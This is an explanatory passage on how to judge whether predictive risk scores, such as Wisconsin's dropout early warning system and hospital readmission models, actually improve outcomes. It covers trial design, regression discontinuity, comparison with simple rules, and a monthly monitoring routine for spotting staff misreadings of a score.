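Education researchers have randomised whole schools to test early warning systems, which identify students at risk of dropping out. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. Roughly half the schools introduced an early warning system. After a year, they had slightly less chronic absence than the other schools, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar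 results. Both trials were too short to measure graduation properly, and schools in the larger one had a lot of trouble putting the system into practice.

Trials that measure outcomes also need many patients. Suppose a trial has two arms, each with 100 follow-up places per 1,000 patients. Staff choose no better than a lottery in the first arm and perfectly in the second. Readmissions would be 14.4% in the first arm and 13.3% in the second. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 15,000 patients in each arm. The difference in decisions would be obvious much sooner, because group B would get 20% of the places in the first arm and 100% in the second. A small trial can therefore show that a score changes decisions without showing whether it affects outcomes.

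### Before-and-after comparisons

Most organisations give a new score to everyone at once and then compare this year with last year. This is cheap and tests the score in full use, but anything else that changed can produce the same result. Liu and colleagues make this point about American courts, which often adopted risk scores as part of a wider bail reform. If fewer defendants stay in jail afterwards, the reason may be the new score or the new rules. The lower death rate that Boussina and colleagues found after a hospital introduced its sepsis system could also be partly due to other improvements in care.

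Readmissions can also fall by chance. If the hospital has 148 readmissions among 1,000 patients one year and 130 the next, the manager may credit the new model, but the counts for two years can differ by about 30 through chance alone.

An organisation can get stronger evidence by introducing the score at different hospitals at different times. If readmissions fall at each hospital soon after it gets the score, but not at the hospitals still waiting, a mild winter is unlikely to explain the drop. The hospitals may still differ in other ways, particularly if the most enthusiastic ones go first, so it helps to randomise the order.

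### Comparing people near a cut-off

When a score triggers a label at a fixed cutoff, people just above and just below it are nearly identical, but only those on one side get the label. Comparing the two groups' outcomes is like running a small randomised trial. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

Perdomo and colleagues used it on Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools get a list of students marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

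The system ranks students well. Among about 215,000 students, nearly 97% of those with a green label graduated on time, compared with 83% for yellow and just under 70% for red. A teacher who takes red to mean "will drop out" would be wrong about more than two-thirds of the students with that label.

The underlying probabilities are even easier to misread because they are too low. White students with an 80% graduation rate had scores of around 35%, while non-White students with the same rate had scores closer to 60%. A counsellor who took these scores literally would be far too pessimistic about both groups. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would also reach the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

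The researchers tested whether the red label helped students by comparing 1,888 who were close to the cutoff between yellow and red. Those who got the red label were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. Students labeled yellow instead of green were an estimated 2.2 points more likely to graduate on time, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

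Liu and colleagues summarise this study as suggesting weak or null effects. It would be fairer to call the results inconclusive, because the data are also compatible with a large benefit. Even 4.8 points is about the difference in graduation rate between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

The comparison also measures only the effect of a red label instead of a yellow one, for students near the line. It doesn't show what a red label does for students at much higher risk, or what would happen without the system, since schools were warned about students with yellow labels too. Although the state had records on hundreds of thousands of students, fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the line to use. A single hospital would have very few patients that close. The design also fails if staff can move a score across the line, because the people on the two sides are then no longer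 alike.

### What separates success from failure?

The clearest success in Liu and colleagues' list is at Georgia State University, where Rossman and colleagues found in a six-year randomised trial that a data-driven advising protocol raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The effect is large, the design is strong, and the trial measured the outcome the university cares about.

But the trial tested an advising protocol, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the predictions and how much from the advising. A hospital could separate the two with three groups of patients. The first gets usual care. In the second, nurses choose who gets a place in the follow-up programme without seeing a score. In the third, nurses see the score before choosing. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the programme, and the difference between the last two measures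 the effect of the score.

A comparison with Wisconsin suggests that what happens after a warning matters. Georgia State's protocol included a response to the warning, while Wisconsin issued labels and left schools to decide what to do. Perdomo and colleagues think a lack of guidance and resources may explain Wisconsin's uncertain results, though they say this needs closer study in schools.

They also question whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. Facts about a student's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full model, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They argue that directing help to students in such schools would raise graduation rates as much as the individual scores do, and would be cheaper and easier to explain. They assume that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. The reminders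 in New York showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places unlike Wisconsin.

Every organisation should still compare its model with a simple rule. Without a model, a hospital might offer follow-up to anyone with two admissions in the past year, rather than choosing patients at random. If that rule does nearly as well, the model may not be worth the cost of buying and maintaining it.

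The failures happened at different points. Epic's predictions missed most cases, and the Swiss caseworkers didn't use their recommendations. The Dane County judge responded to the PSA but made as many errors as before. One possible reason is that the PSA is built from age and criminal history, which a judge may already know. So a score seems most likely to help when it contains information people don't already have and they have an effective action to take. This fits the evidence, but the evidence comes from a handful of systems in very different settings. Most of the other systems have no outcome study. Raji and Liu cite a 2022 survey by Plana and colleagues that found only 41 randomised trials of machine learning in healthcare, many of which didn't follow reporting standards.

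### A monitoring routine

A hospital can't run a large trial every year, but it can notice when staff start to misread a score. The starting point is the record of each decision described earlier, to which the hospital should add a few things:

- whether the score was on the screen, and in what form
- the threshold in force that day
- whether the patient accepted the place and actually got the calls
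- the same outcome, over the same period, for patients who didn't get a place.

It should also decide some cases near the threshold by lot. If there are more eligible patients than places, drawing lots among those whose estimated benefit is close to the threshold does little harm, because the hospital has little reason to prefer one over another.

Here are some patterns to look for each month:

| Pattern in the records | Possible misreading | What to check |
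|---|---|---|
| Places go to group A while group B waits | Staff take risk for benefit | Whether the screen shows the effect of follow-up |
| Staff treat flagged patients at 30% and 60% alike | Staff think "high risk" is a single level | Whether they can see the probability |
| First estimates cluster around the patient's percentile | Staff take a rank for a probability | The label next to the number |
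| Final estimates exceed the score mostly for heart patients | Staff count heart failure twice | Whether they know which inputs the model uses |
| Patients with follow-up come back less often than their scores predict | Managers think the model is failing | The readmission rate among similar patients without follow-up |

These patterns can have causes other than misreading. For example, nurses might favour group A because they believe the sickest should come first. The quickest way to check is to ask the nurses. Once a quarter, someone could show a few of them a screen and have them finish the sentence "Of 100 patients with this score, about 60 will…". If they finish it in different ways, the label needs rewriting.

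The first estimates can also show whether staff rely on the score in the right cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two kinds of loss: loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and loss from failing to tell when it is the better guide. Suppose a nurse and the score disagree about 100 patients, and the score is the better guide for 70 of them. If the nurse follows the score for 70 patients, her overall rate looks ideal. But if she picks those 70 at random, she'll choose the better guide only 58 times on average, compared with 70 if she always followed the score. Telling her to trust the score more, or to trust it less, won't teach her to recognize the cases where it is the better guide.

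A related check looks for unused information. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people's decisions should vary with the information they use. Among patients without follow-up whose chance of coming back nurses estimated at about 30% after seeing the score, the hospital can check whether those with higher scores came back more often. If they did, the nurses are giving the score too little weight. The hospital can also compare patients with the same score to see whether those who worried the nurses more came back more often. If they did, the nurses have information that the score doesn't reflect, and the hospital should find out what it is.

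Once a year, the hospital should compare readmissions between patients who won the draw for places and those who lost it. It should pool the results over several years or with other hospitals, because one year's numbers will be too small. It should also decide in advance what results would make it change how it uses the score, because the people who bought the model could easily explain away disappointing results afterwards. For example, it might agree to stop showing the score if nurses who see it choose no better than nurses who use the two-admissions rule.
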